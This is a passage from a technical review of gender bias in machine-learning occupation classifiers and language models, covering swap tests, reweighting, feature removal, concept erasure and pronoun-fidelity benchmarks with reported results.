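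The attention weights are weaker evidence than a swap test. The weights in each biography add up to one, so deleting "she" redistributes its weight among the remaining words, and the weight on "women" could rise for that reason alone. A large weight also doesn't show which occupation a word makes the model more likely to predict. Because the network processes neighbouring words together, the weight on "women" may partly reflect a phrase such as "women's health", which is relevant to some medical jobs.

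Another result from De-Arteaga and colleagues shows how hard the attention weights are to interpret. When the network trained on scrubbed text was given biographies with the pronouns left in, it gave "she" much more attention than the network trained with pronouns did. They attribute this to the word embeddings, which let the network respond to words absent from its training data. A more direct way to test whether "women" acts as a proxy would be to replace it with a neutral word and check whether the label changes. Developers who scrub the training data but not the biographies the classifier later receives may bring the gender cue back.

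### Writing style among women

The TPR gap doesn't measure differences among women in an occupation. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, Mackey and colleagues (2021) compared women in the same occupation with each other to see whether a classifier favours a more masculine style of writing.

They first trained a model to predict from scrubbed text whether a biography had used "she" or "he", giving men and women equal weight within each occupation. The model was right 68% of the time. They used its probability of "she" as a score for how feminine a biography was. The model's word weights had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings that American undergraduates gave to 600 words, which suggests that the score reflects common stereotypes to some extent.

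For each occupation, they then used only women's biographies to calculate the correlation between this score and the probability that an occupation classifier assigned to the correct label. The correlation tended to be negative in mostly male occupations, meaning that the correct label got a higher probability when a woman's biography resembled men's. In mostly female occupations, the correct label tended to get a higher probability when the biography was more feminine.

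Some gendered words are legitimate evidence of occupation, such as "computer", which is slightly masculine by this score but helps identify software engineers. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a second score for each occupation, using only words that were not significantly more common in that occupation than in others. The table gives the rank correlation across the 28 occupations between the effect of feminine style and the female share.

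| Occupation classifier | Score from all words | Score from occupation-irrelevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Word embeddings | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BERT | 0.46 | −0.04 |

When the score uses only words unrelated to the job, the pattern partly remains for the two simpler classifiers but disappears for BERT. This suggests that BERT responds mainly to words that also indicate the occupation. For example, writing about operations may make a female surgeon both more similar to male surgeons and easier to recognise as a surgeon.

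Closing the TPR gap doesn't necessarily remove this pattern. Cheng and colleagues also applied a common correction that sets separate decision thresholds for men and women. It reduced the gap to zero but left the ranking of women within each occupation unchanged, so the women with the most masculine biographies kept their advantage in male-dominated occupations.

### Why accuracy barely falls

De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers were about as accurate on biographies with the gender cues deleted as on complete ones. If using gender lowers average error, deleting the cues should have raised it. The classifiers may have used proxies for gender instead, or gender may affect the label only in the few biographies whose text leaves the occupation in doubt.

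Proxies exist, but they are a poor replacement for a pronoun. In the surgeon and nurse example, using gender as the only clue raises accuracy from 50% to 87.5%. A proxy that identifies gender correctly 68% of the time would raise it only to 63.5%, about a third of the gain. The proxies were also in the text before scrubbing, so the original classifiers already benefited somewhat from them. *What's in a Name?* tested two training methods for reducing bias and found that they had even less effect on scrubbed biographies than on complete ones. It attributes this to scrubbing, which had probably already removed most of the information about gender.

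Concept erasure also removes proxies for gender. It alters a model's internal representation of a biography until another classifier can hardly predict gender from it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that stricter erasure lowered gender prediction accuracy from 56.8% to 54.0% and occupation accuracy from 68.5% to 54.2%. This might suggest that the proxies contributed a great deal to occupation accuracy.

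However, much of that loss may come from the erasure method. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compares methods that all reduce gender prediction accuracy to about 56%. Occupation accuracy was about 74% with the paper's own method, but 56% and 61% with two versions of an earlier one. Some loss is still unavoidable. Jourdan and colleagues calculate that occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy, so a representation that predicts gender with only 56% accuracy can't contain complete information about occupation.

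The other explanation fits the swap test better. The bag-of-words classifier gave the same label with either set of pronouns in 94.5% of biographies, so the pronouns could have decided the label in at most 5.5%. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) derives why a cue would work this way. If gender and the job-related text are independent given the occupation, and the model has learned the true probabilities, a gender cue shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every biography, as it did in the surgeon and nurse example. In that example, swapping the cue changes the label only if the text alone gives "surgeon" a probability between 0.11 and 0.86. The next table shows how often the label changes as the text becomes more informative, and how much accuracy the classifier gains by using gender.

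| Accuracy with text alone | Labels that change in a swap | Accuracy gained by using gender |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 47% | 8 points |
| 93% | 18% | 3 points |
| 98% | 6% | 1 point |

The bag-of-words classifier changed 5.5% of its labels and the recurrent network changed 4.6%, rates closest to the one in the last row. Deleting the cue would lower accuracy by about one point in that row, and probably by less in the real data, where many occupations are less unbalanced than surgeons and nurses. A loss that small is consistent with accuracy staying "roughly the same". The word-embedding classifier changed 12.2% of its labels, so its result is harder to explain. Proxies or better use of the remaining words may have made up some of its loss.

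Ambiguity therefore better explains the unchanged accuracy, and differences in the text are needed to explain the gaps that remain after scrubbing. Scrubbing can't show whether a classifier uses those differences as clues to gender or just recognises the majority's way of writing more easily. Stable accuracy also doesn't mean that the cue was harmless, because a 10-point change in how often a classifier recognises female surgeons moves overall accuracy by only 0.05 points.

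## Experiments that change the training data or the cost of errors

Deleting a gender cue shows whether a classifier relied on it, but not why. According to the average-error argument, classifiers rely on these cues because mistakes about female surgeons and male nurses are too few to raise the average error much. The argument's third prediction is that gaps shrink when those mistakes add more to that average. To test this, researchers leave the cues in the text and change who is in the training data or how much each person's error counts.

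### Male professors and female nurses

If the training data contain no counter-stereotypical cases, a rule based on gender makes no errors on them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, created this situation by training a classifier only on the biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender then predicts the label perfectly, while the rest of the text identifies the occupation about 93% of the time, so the average-error argument implies that the classifier will rely on gender.

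The linear classifier took as input the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed. The researchers tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They compared each predicted label with the person's occupation and, separately, with their gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female.

A label for a female professor or a male nurse can match the occupation or the gender, but not both. The two scores therefore determine the accuracy on these people:

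accuracy on counter-stereotypical cases = occupation score − gender score + 50

The last two columns of the table come from this calculation and the matching one for the other two groups.

| Classifier | Matches occupation | Matches gender | Male professors and female nurses correct | Female professors and male nurses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without exceptions | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
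| Gender features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Gender features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on four equal groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The classifier trained on data without exceptions to the gender pattern made almost no mistakes on people who fitted the pattern, but it mislabelled three quarters of those who didn't. It had learned something about the two jobs, since a rule based only on gender would have mislabelled everyone who didn't fit the pattern.

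### Removing the gender features

Marks and colleagues then tried to repair the classifier without adding counter-stereotypical cases. They used sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large set. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it.

The researchers found 67 features that mattered to the classifier's predictions and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the job. One of the 55 responds to female words in women's biographies and makes words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that responds to "nurse" and "RN". Setting the 55 features to zero raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses from 24.5% to 84.5%, and lowered it by about 7 points on male professors and female nurses.

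Retraining the linear classifier on the same one-sided data, with the gender features still set to zero, brought overall accuracy to 93.1%. This matches the accuracy of the classifier trained on four equal groups, even though the one-sided data included no female professors or male nurses. The text contained enough evidence of occupation, but the original training did little to make the classifier use it.

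The result also weakens another explanation for gender gaps, that women and men in the same job write different kinds of biography. A classifier whose only examples of professors were men recognised female professors well once it couldn't use gender. However, professors and nurses do very different work, so this may not hold for occupations as similar as surgeon and physician.

The choice of internal unit affected accuracy. When the researchers removed 55 individual neurons, accuracy reached only 75.5%, even though they had chosen the neurons using balanced data.

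*SAEBench* (2025) turned the experiment into a standard test of sparse autoencoders, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version of it. Instead of a person judging each feature, a program selects those with the most influence on a classifier trained to predict gender. The score is the share of the possible improvement that removing them achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

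By this formula, the hand-picked features in the original experiment score (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two larger models from Google, Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and Gemma-2-9B (about 9 billion). The table shows their results with the original method of removing features.

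| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B: accuracy | Gemma-2-2B: worst group | Gemma-2-9B: accuracy | Gemma-2-9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without exceptions | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| Gender features removed | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| Gender features removed, then retrained | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| Trained on four equal groups | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

With Gemma-2-2B, a much larger language model than Pythia, the classifier got only 4.1% of the worst group right, compared with 24.4% with Pythia. Removing the gender features alone also helped less than it had with Pythia, and most of the improvement came from retraining. Yin and colleagues propose a faster way to find the features. It gave slightly higher overall accuracy after retraining, at 95.1% and 96.9%.

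### Making rare errors cost more

Real datasets contain exceptions to the correlation between occupation and gender, so a developer can make each one count for more. *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) compares several ways to do this on the online biographies. Each reweighting scheme has its own formula, in which n is the number of biographies, n(g) the number of people of gender g, n(y) the number in occupation y, and n(y,g) the number of people of gender g in occupation y.

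- Balancing the genders overall: weight = n ÷ (2 × n(g))
- Balancing the genders within each occupation: weight = n(y) ÷ (2 × n(y,g))
- Balancing all 56 groups: weight = n ÷ (56 × n(y,g))

The group sizes in the training data give these approximate weights:

| What the weights balance | Female surgeon | Male surgeon | Female rapper | Male professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genders overall | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
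| Genders within each occupation | 3.4 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| All 56 groups | 3.5 | 0.6 | 52 | 0.1 |

Balanced sampling pursues the same goals by removing biographies from the training data. To balance the genders within each occupation, a developer keeps every biography from the less common gender and an equal number from the other, which preserves about three quarters of the biographies. Balancing all 56 groups of occupation and gender requires cutting each group to the size of the smallest, the 88 female rappers, which would leave only 4,928 (56 × 88) of roughly 257,000 training biographies.

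Han and colleagues trained a small neural network on a fixed BERT model's representations of the biographies. The gap in the next table is the root mean square over the 28 occupations.

| Training | Accuracy | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Genders balanced overall | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Genders balanced within each occupation | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| All 56 groups balanced | 74.7% | 7.4 |

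Balancing the total numbers of men and women had almost no effect, because it leaves the link between gender and occupation in place. Balancing them within each occupation breaks that link, and the gap fell by about 40%. This is the clearest support from biographies for the third prediction. Accuracy also fell by 2.9 points, as expected under that prediction when the classifier loses a useful cue.

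Balancing all 56 groups lowered performance by 7.6 points. Female surgeons have nearly the same weight under both schemes, so most of the extra drop probably comes from treating rare occupations as if they were common. Professors are 30% of the test data, and balancing all the groups gives a male professor about a ninth of his weight in ordinary training.

If the argument is right, the gap should be zero with equal weights, as long as men and women in an occupation write the same kinds of biography. The measured gap was 9.7 points. Random variation explains some of that, since the groups in the test data are small enough that the measured gap would be roughly 4 points even if every true gap were zero. The rest is probably due to differences in what men and women write and to the difficulty of learning from a few hundred examples, which weights can't fix.

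### Giving the classifier gender directly

Under the average-error argument, gender is harmful only because of how the groups are weighted. Han and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding each person's gender to the classifier's input, using separate parts of the network for men and women.

As the argument predicts, adding gender as an input widened the gap under ordinary training but not when the genders were balanced within each occupation. Under ordinary training, the gap grew from 16.0 to 19.2 points, while accuracy rose from 82.3% to 82.4%. With balancing, the gap narrowed slightly to 9.2 points and accuracy stayed at 79.4%.

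### Minimising the worst group's loss

Reweighting fixes the weights before training starts. Group-robust training, usually known as group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

worst-group loss = the largest, over all groups, of the average loss within the group

Training then concentrates on the group the model does worst on, until it does worse on another group. If female surgeons are harder to recognise than male nurses, the surgeons can end up with more weight even though the data contains more of them than male nurses.

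In the surgeon and nurse example with gender as the only clue, the best classifier under this loss ignores gender, as it does with equal weights.

Most tests of group DRO use image collections and sentence pairs, and it does well on them. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the standard to match, and their method came within 0.9 points of its worst-group accuracy on average. Their method doesn't require group labels for the training examples. It trains an ordinary model first and uses that model's predictions to guess which examples break the pattern. An earlier method gives extra weight to the examples the first model gets wrong. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy was 81.1% with the earlier method and 88.8% with theirs.

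Those datasets have only a few groups. The biographies have 56, and the worst one might come from an occupation that is hard to recognise for both genders, so focusing on it wouldn't necessarily narrow any gender gap. *RobustDebias* (2026) reports that a version of group DRO gave BERT the best gender score on CrowS-Pairs but was unstable across other models. CrowS-Pairs tests whether a language model finds stereotyped sentences more likely than similar alternatives.

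### When reweighting stops working

Reweighting has little effect once a network has memorised the rare cases, as the large networks in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments did. If a network assigns a probability of 0.999 to the correct label for a female surgeon, the penalty is 0.001, and a weight of 13.3 raises it only to 0.013.

The network in Han and colleagues' experiment was small and worked from fixed representations, so it could memorise little of its training data. The same formula will probably help less when all of BERT's weights are adjusted over many passes through the data. One warning sign is near-perfect training accuracy on the rare groups but low accuracy on new members of those groups. Stopping training earlier or leaving out majority examples can help.

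### Penalising unstable cues

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested a way to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender without giving it gender labels. They made ten pairs of occupations, each with one mostly male and one mostly female occupation, and built two training sets for each pair. In one set, 99% of people had the typical gender for their occupation, and in the other, 80% did. They also made a random quarter of the labels wrong, which limits how well the text can predict the label during training.

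The method, invariant risk minimisation, adds a penalty to the loss on each training set:

total = sum over training sets of [average loss + λ × (slope of the loss)²]

The slope measures how much the loss would change if all the classifier's scores were slightly larger or smaller, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A classifier that relies on gender has a steep slope in both sets. If gender were the only clue and all labels were correct, the best log-odds would be 4.6 in the 99% set and 1.4 in the 80% set. Fitting both sets together gives 2.1, which is too low for the 99% set and too high for the 80% set. Evidence that is equally reliable in both sets doesn't cause this mismatch.

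The test data reversed the link between gender and occupation. Ordinary training averaged 43.4% accuracy, and the penalised version averaged 78.8%. The table shows four of the ten pairs.

| Pair of occupations | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney and paralegal | 8.4% | 47.1% |
| Physician and nurse | 35.0% | 83.6% |
| DJ and nurse | 47.1% | 91.7% |
| Rapper and paralegal | 77.3% | 86.9% |

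The researchers chose five pairs with similar biographies and five with very different ones. Ordinary training averaged 28.3% on the similar pairs and 58.4% on the different ones. This supports the second prediction, that gaps are larger when the text leaves more doubt about the occupation. The classifier, the penalty and the strength of the gender link were the same for every pair, so the test is more controlled than a comparison of occupations in the full dataset. Similarity doesn't fully explain the results, because DJ and nurse are very different jobs, yet the classifier still got fewer than half of the reversed cases right with ordinary training.

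In nine experiments on reviews, news articles and film descriptions, the penalty lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data resembling the training data, where the usual pattern still holds. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed model, and they warn that a network large enough to fit all the training data may satisfy the penalty without becoming more reliable on new data.

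### Why debiased word embeddings made the gap larger

Another approach changes the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, before the classifier trains on them. The standard method finds a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", then removes it from neutral words like "nurse" but keeps it in words explicitly about gender. Prost and colleagues used a recurrent network to test this method on the biographies, along with a stronger version that removes the direction from every word.

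| Input | Accuracy | Average TPR gap (points) | Accuracy of predicting gender from the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 81.8% | 9.1 | 86% |
| Scrubbed text | 80.4% | 7.0 | 68% |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 6.9 | 66% |

The standard method increased the gap by almost a third. To find out why, the researchers measured how far each biography leans towards the male or female end of the gender direction, averaged over all its words. With the original embeddings, men's and women's biographies overlap heavily on this measure, because about 95% of the words are neutral and their small random leanings blur the signal from "he" and "she". The two groups separate clearly with only the gender-specific words.

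Removing the gender direction from neutral words therefore removes noise around the pronouns and makes gender easier to detect. The training data and the loss function had not changed, so using gender still improved the network's predictions. The standard method had performed well on tests of the embeddings, such as analogies, but those tests don't include a classifier that can use the words that still carry gender.

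The strong version gives "he" and "she" the same embedding, so the network receives a complete sentence but gets the same input for either word. It reduced the gap about as much as scrubbing did and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, compared with 1.4 for scrubbing. Most of the reduction came from making the pairs identical. Removing the gender direction from all words without that step left a gap of 10.3 points, larger than with the original embeddings.

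### Removing gender from the whole representation

Iterative nullspace projection applies the same idea to the representation of an entire biography. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats until a linear classifier can no longer predict gender. In Han and colleagues' comparison, this lowered the gap from 16.0 to 6.7 points, the smallest gap of any method they tested on the biographies, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 70.5%. Some of that loss is unavoidable, as with the concept erasure methods in the previous section.

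Adversarial training uses a second network to predict gender from the classifier's internal representation, and trains the classifier to be accurate while making that prediction fail. This lowered the gap to 12.7 points and accuracy to 81.1%. Balancing the genders within each occupation reduced the gap by nearly twice as much, but lowered accuracy by a little over twice as much. Training with balanced data took about half as long.

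Both methods require each person's gender during training. *What's in a Name?* uses first names instead. Its method adds a penalty when the predicted probability of the correct occupation is related to the embedding of the person's name, which carries information about both gender and race. The classifier doesn't use the name after training, and the researchers used gender and race labels only to measure the results. Gaps for both gender and race shrank with almost no loss in the overall true positive rate.

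Jourdan and colleagues add a penalty for differences between the scores that men and women receive:

total = average loss + λ × (distance between the two distributions of scores)²

Comparing the scores for all 28 occupations at once would make training slow, so they apply the penalty only to chosen occupations, such as surgeon and model. They report less bias than with scrubbing. The penalty acts directly on the model's outputs, so it can reduce a gap caused by pronouns, proxies or differences in content.

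### Pre-training or fine-tuning data

BERT learns associations from general text in pre-training and is then fine-tuned on the biographies, so either stage could cause a gap. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether stereotypes pass from a pre-trained model to the classifiers built from it. They found that reducing bias in the pre-trained model may not help after fine-tuning, and that improving the fine-tuning data is more promising.

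Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar experiments and reached mostly the same conclusions. They measured bias in the pre-trained BERT from the probabilities it gave to "he" and "she" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". They measured bias in the fine-tuned classifier by dividing women's true positive rate in each occupation by men's. They then fine-tuned BERT again after either adding random noise to its embeddings or replacing all its weights with random ones. In both cases, the classifier's pattern of bias across occupations stayed much the same.

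This is good evidence that the biographies can produce the gaps without a contribution from pre-training. The researchers also report a regression in which the female share in the biographies had a larger coefficient than the bias of the pre-trained model. The regression is weaker evidence, because one variable is a share and the other is a difference in log-probabilities, so their coefficients aren't directly comparable.

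Balancing the fine-tuning data did not shrink the gaps, although it should have if those data caused them. Baksi and colleagues removed biographies of the majority gender in each occupation, and the pre-trained BERT's bias stayed stable however many they left out. In their abstract, they give a different impression by writing that slight changes to co-occurrence rates have a significant effect. Steed and colleagues state that simple changes of this kind are ineffective once a model has been pre-trained.

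These results count against the third prediction and are hard to reconcile with the improvement Han and colleagues got from balancing. Memorisation is not an obvious explanation, because Sagawa and colleagues' large networks did best when the groups were equal in size. The experiments differ in two ways that might explain the conflict. Han and colleagues kept BERT fixed, while Baksi and colleagues adjusted all of its weights. Baksi and colleagues also scrubbed the pronouns first, so balancing could affect only the remaining gaps, some of which may come from real differences in how men and women describe their work. Nobody has yet run both kinds of balancing on the same model and the same text to distinguish these possibilities.

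Baksi and colleagues had more success when they deleted proxies for gender. They searched BERT's embeddings for words close to "he" and "she", removed the 75 strongest from the biographies and fine-tuned again. Bias fell for every occupation in the pre-trained model and almost disappeared in a BERT with random starting weights. Pre-training may therefore contribute to bias by teaching the model which words go with which gender, even if the fine-tuning data determine which occupations the bias affects.

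An extra stage of training before fine-tuning may still help. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tunes a model on one task using a bias-reduction method, then fine-tunes it on another task without one. The tests included predicting occupations from short biographies, and the paper concludes that the approach is promising, though challenges remain. Unlike adding noise to a pre-trained model, the first stage trains the model to perform a task without relying on the cue.

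A large language model that labels biographies from an instruction has no fine-tuning data to balance. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* compared several existing remedies on Llama-3.1. Without them, the model had a root-mean-square gap of 28.5 points and an accuracy of 72.4%. Adding a prefix to the prompt raised accuracy to 73.7% but widened the gap slightly, to 28.9 points. Self-debiasing raised accuracy to 76.5% and narrowed the gap to 25.9 points.

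## Tests of whether language models infer gender from an occupation

The biography experiments measured how gender affects a predicted occupation. A language model writing about a surgeon often has to infer the surgeon's gender from the occupation, because English sentences soon need a pronoun. The average-error argument also applies here, but its prediction depends on whether the text has already stated the surgeon's gender.

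### What matching the frequencies implies

Suppose that in a model's training text, "he" follows the words "the surgeon said that" 85 times in 100 and "she" follows them 15 times. The model's average loss then depends on the probability it gives to "he":

| Probability of "he" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 0.423 |
| 0.95 | 0.493 |
| 0.99 | 0.699 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives "he" a probability of 0.85, its frequency in the text. A model that gave "he" a probability of 0.99 would have a slightly higher loss than one that ignored the occupation. By this argument, a model that samples from its probabilities should copy the frequencies without exaggerating them.

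If an earlier sentence says that the surgeon had just eaten and "her" stomach was full, the next pronoun for the surgeon is "she" in nearly all such texts. A model that matches frequencies in context should give "she" a probability close to one, and the occupation should make almost no difference. Writing "he" would raise the loss, so minimising average error can't explain why a model that understands the text would do so.

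The model does have to work out that "her" refers to the surgeon, which is harder when the text mentions a second person. If the context favours "she" by odds of 20 to 1, and the occupation favours "he" by 85 to 15, the combined odds are:

20 × (15 ÷ 85) = 3.5 to 1, a probability of 0.78 for "she"

A model that follows the text less well might extract odds of only 3 to 1 in favor of "she" from the same context. The probability of "she" is then 0.35, so the model will usually write "he". For a male surgeon, equally weak evidence still gives "he" a probability of 0.94. This fits the second prediction, because the occupation matters less as the model extracts more from the text.

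### The first pronoun tests

In 2018, two groups of researchers published WinoBias and Winogender, sets of template sentences about people in various occupations. Testers compare how a model handles versions of a sentence that fit a gender stereotype with how it handles versions that break it (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, *ProText*, 2026).

*Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) gives an example from WinoPron, a revision of Winogender. A janitor warns a child not to step on the wet floor, so that "his work" won't be undone. A second version changes "his" to "her". The work is the janitor's in both versions, so a model that picks the janitor for "his" and the child for "her" must be relying on an assumption about gender.

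*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) cites research from 2022 which found that language models linked pronouns to people more reliably when the pairing fitted a stereotype.

In 2023, Hadas Kotek, Rikker Dockum and David Sun instead used prompts with an ambiguous pronoun. Gadhia and colleagues report that the models Kotek's team tested exaggerated stereotypes well beyond the shares of men and women in the American workforce. Some of that exaggeration could come from models giving only their most likely answer.

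By 2025, leading commercial models usually kept the gender stated in a text. For *ProText*, 100 writers produced 640 short texts, and Kotek and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite each one, once as journalism and once as humour. When the original used "he" or "she", fewer than 5% of the rewrites changed the person's gender. In many of the texts, the pronoun went against the stereotype. Of those about stereotypically male occupations, for example, 20 used "she" and 10 used "he". The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than either of these models and probably keep stated pronouns at least as well.

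### Keeping a stated pronoun when two people are present

A model can often pass a test about one person by copying the only pronoun in the text. To rule this out, Gautam and colleagues created more than 5 million short texts about 60 occupations, and many of the texts include a second person. In one, an accountant has just eaten a big meal, so "her" stomach is full, and a taxpayer needs coffee because "their" day started early. The last sentence is about the accountant's charges for preparing tax returns, and the model should fill the blank before "charges" with "her".

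Researchers tested 37 versions of language models, with between 11 million and 70 billion parameters. For each text, the models chose between forms of "he", "she", "they" and the newer pronoun "xe". Two people who did the same task on 600 of the texts were 99.8% accurate.

Without an introductory sentence stating the person's pronoun, all the models tended to prefer "he". With that sentence, they mostly reused the pronoun, and the best model reached 95% accuracy. The models were most accurate with "he", less accurate with "she", and worst with "they" and "xe". Adding one sentence about another person with a different pronoun lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

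The lower accuracy for "she" is weak evidence of an occupational stereotype. A general preference for "he" would produce the same difference even if a model treated nurses and surgeons the same. The drop in accuracy with a second person also has another likely cause, since the model may repeat the most recent pronoun.

Training a model to reason step by step helps somewhat with pronoun problems. Gautam compared six open models with versions trained further on reasoning produced by DeepSeek-R1, mostly about mathematics, code and logic. Averaged over six sets of pronoun problems, accuracy rose by 31% relative to the original models. But most of the models were still only slightly better than guessing on texts with two people.

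Some of the improvement came from learning to follow instructions, which five of the six original models had not been trained to do. The sixth, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, gained less and got worse on two of the simpler problem sets. Gautam also examined 116 answers that became correct after the extra training. The reasoning looked plausible in 78% of them, but some of it relied on gender stereotypes, so a correct pronoun doesn't guarantee that the model ignored the occupation.

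These results look much worse than the 5% figure from *ProText*, but the tasks differ. Most *ProText* writers described one main person, often with several pronouns, and the commercial models had the whole text to rewrite. The models Gautam tested are also smaller and older than today's leading models, so the 34-point drop is not an estimate of how often the leading models make this mistake.

### Competing signals inside the models

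Wrong answers alone can't always show which cue misled a model. If a text mentions a male technician and then a female customer, and the model calls the technician "she", it has probably repeated the most recent pronoun. If the genders are swapped and the model calls the technician "he", it may have repeated the most recent pronoun or followed the stereotype that technicians are men.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, separated the possible reasons for a model's choice of pronoun by examining its internal activity. In their main example, a technician uses "they" and a customer uses "she". When referring to the technician, a model would choose "they" if it followed the stated pronoun, "she" if it repeated the most recent pronoun, and "he" if it relied on the occupation's stereotype.

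The researchers ran a model on two texts and copied part of its internal activity from the first run into the second. If that part carries the stereotype, the predicted pronoun should change to the one typical of the occupation in the first text. They searched six models for parts that carried each of the three signals and found all three in every model. At the best location for each signal, the copied activity produced the expected pronoun 60% to 100% of the time.

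They then fitted a simple formula to the probabilities of ten models:

score of a pronoun = weight if it is the stated one + weight if it is the most recent + weight if it fits the stereotype

This has the same form as the sum of log-odds for surgeons and nurses. The table shows how closely the formula matched four of the models, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | All three signals | Without the stated pronoun | Without the most recent pronoun | Without the stereotype | Stated pronoun only |
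|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.871 | 0.859 | 0.700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.949 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.959 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.874 |

Across all ten models, the full formula scored between 0.915 and 0.995. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the most recent pronoun and the stereotype, and that the stated pronoun contributes little. The evidence is strongest in Qwen. In Llama, the stated pronoun alone scores 0.949, so the measure can barely distinguish the effects of the different signals.

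The models' internal signals for the stereotype and the stated pronoun also overlap. Both signals connect a pronoun to an occupation, and directions fitted to one often worked about as well for the other. The signal for the most recent pronoun overlapped less with these two.

Disabling parts of a model gave clearer results. In Qwen, the researchers disabled 29 attention heads (components that move information between words) that seemed to carry the technician and the technician's pronoun as a unit. Accuracy fell from 88% to 30%, while disabling 29 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In a separate test, disabling one head that copied the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. The model had the information needed for the correct answer, but a competing signal overrode it. Each of these tests used only 50 examples, and the effects varied between models.

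These findings support the idea that an occupation still influences which pronoun a model uses after the text has stated the person's pronoun. They also show that many errors occur because models confuse the people in the text, which would cause mistakes even in a model that associated every occupation equally with men and women.

### German nouns and machine translation

German is a useful comparison because the noun for an occupation usually shows the person's gender. A male vet is "der Tierarzt" and a female vet is "die Tierärztin", so stereotypes about the occupation should not affect which pronoun a model chooses.

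*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) adapted the English test to German and ran it on seven models. With no introductory sentence, the models almost always matched "er" (he) to masculine nouns and "sie" (she) to feminine ones. Across all the texts with an introduction and up to five sentences about someone else, accuracy was 66.5% for "er" and 63.2% for "sie", a difference that was not statistically significant.

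The models associated some occupations with one gender, overusing the masculine pronoun for hairdressers and chefs and the feminine one for cashiers and stockbrokers. But the pattern often differed between models. It also changed with the pronoun's grammatical case, although a strong stereotype about an occupation should not depend on whether the sentence needs "he" or "him".

The weak stereotypes fit the second prediction, because the noun already specifies the gender. The total number of errors fits less well, because sentences about a second person still lowered accuracy sharply, and repeating that person's pronoun accounted for 57% to 95% of each model's errors. The results may differ for modern chatbots, because the seven models include older ones similar to BERT, and Mewes and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed options.

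The English phrase "the vet" doesn't give a gender, but because of the same feature of German, a translation system has to choose between the masculine "Tierarzt" and the feminine "Tierärztin" unless it uses a less common neutral form. In 2025, Orfeas Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compared the genders that translation systems assigned to such terms with both stereotypes and the actual gender makeup of the workforce.

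Comparing a system's output with stereotypes can give a different result from comparing it with workforce data. A system that treated every accountant as a man would fit the older stereotype of the job but not the American workforce, in which most accountants are women. Researchers also need to include both mostly male and mostly female occupations. A system that always chose the masculine form would seem to follow the stereotype for surgeons, but its masculine translations of "nurse" would show that it was ignoring the occupation.

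### From training text to generated text

Chatbots also add gender where they could leave it out. In the *ProText* experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini often introduced "he" or "she" when the original text used "they" or no pronoun. They wrote "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor, and for neutral terms such as "healthcare worker" they chose "he" more often than "she". Gemini once called a social worker of unstated gender a "nice lady".

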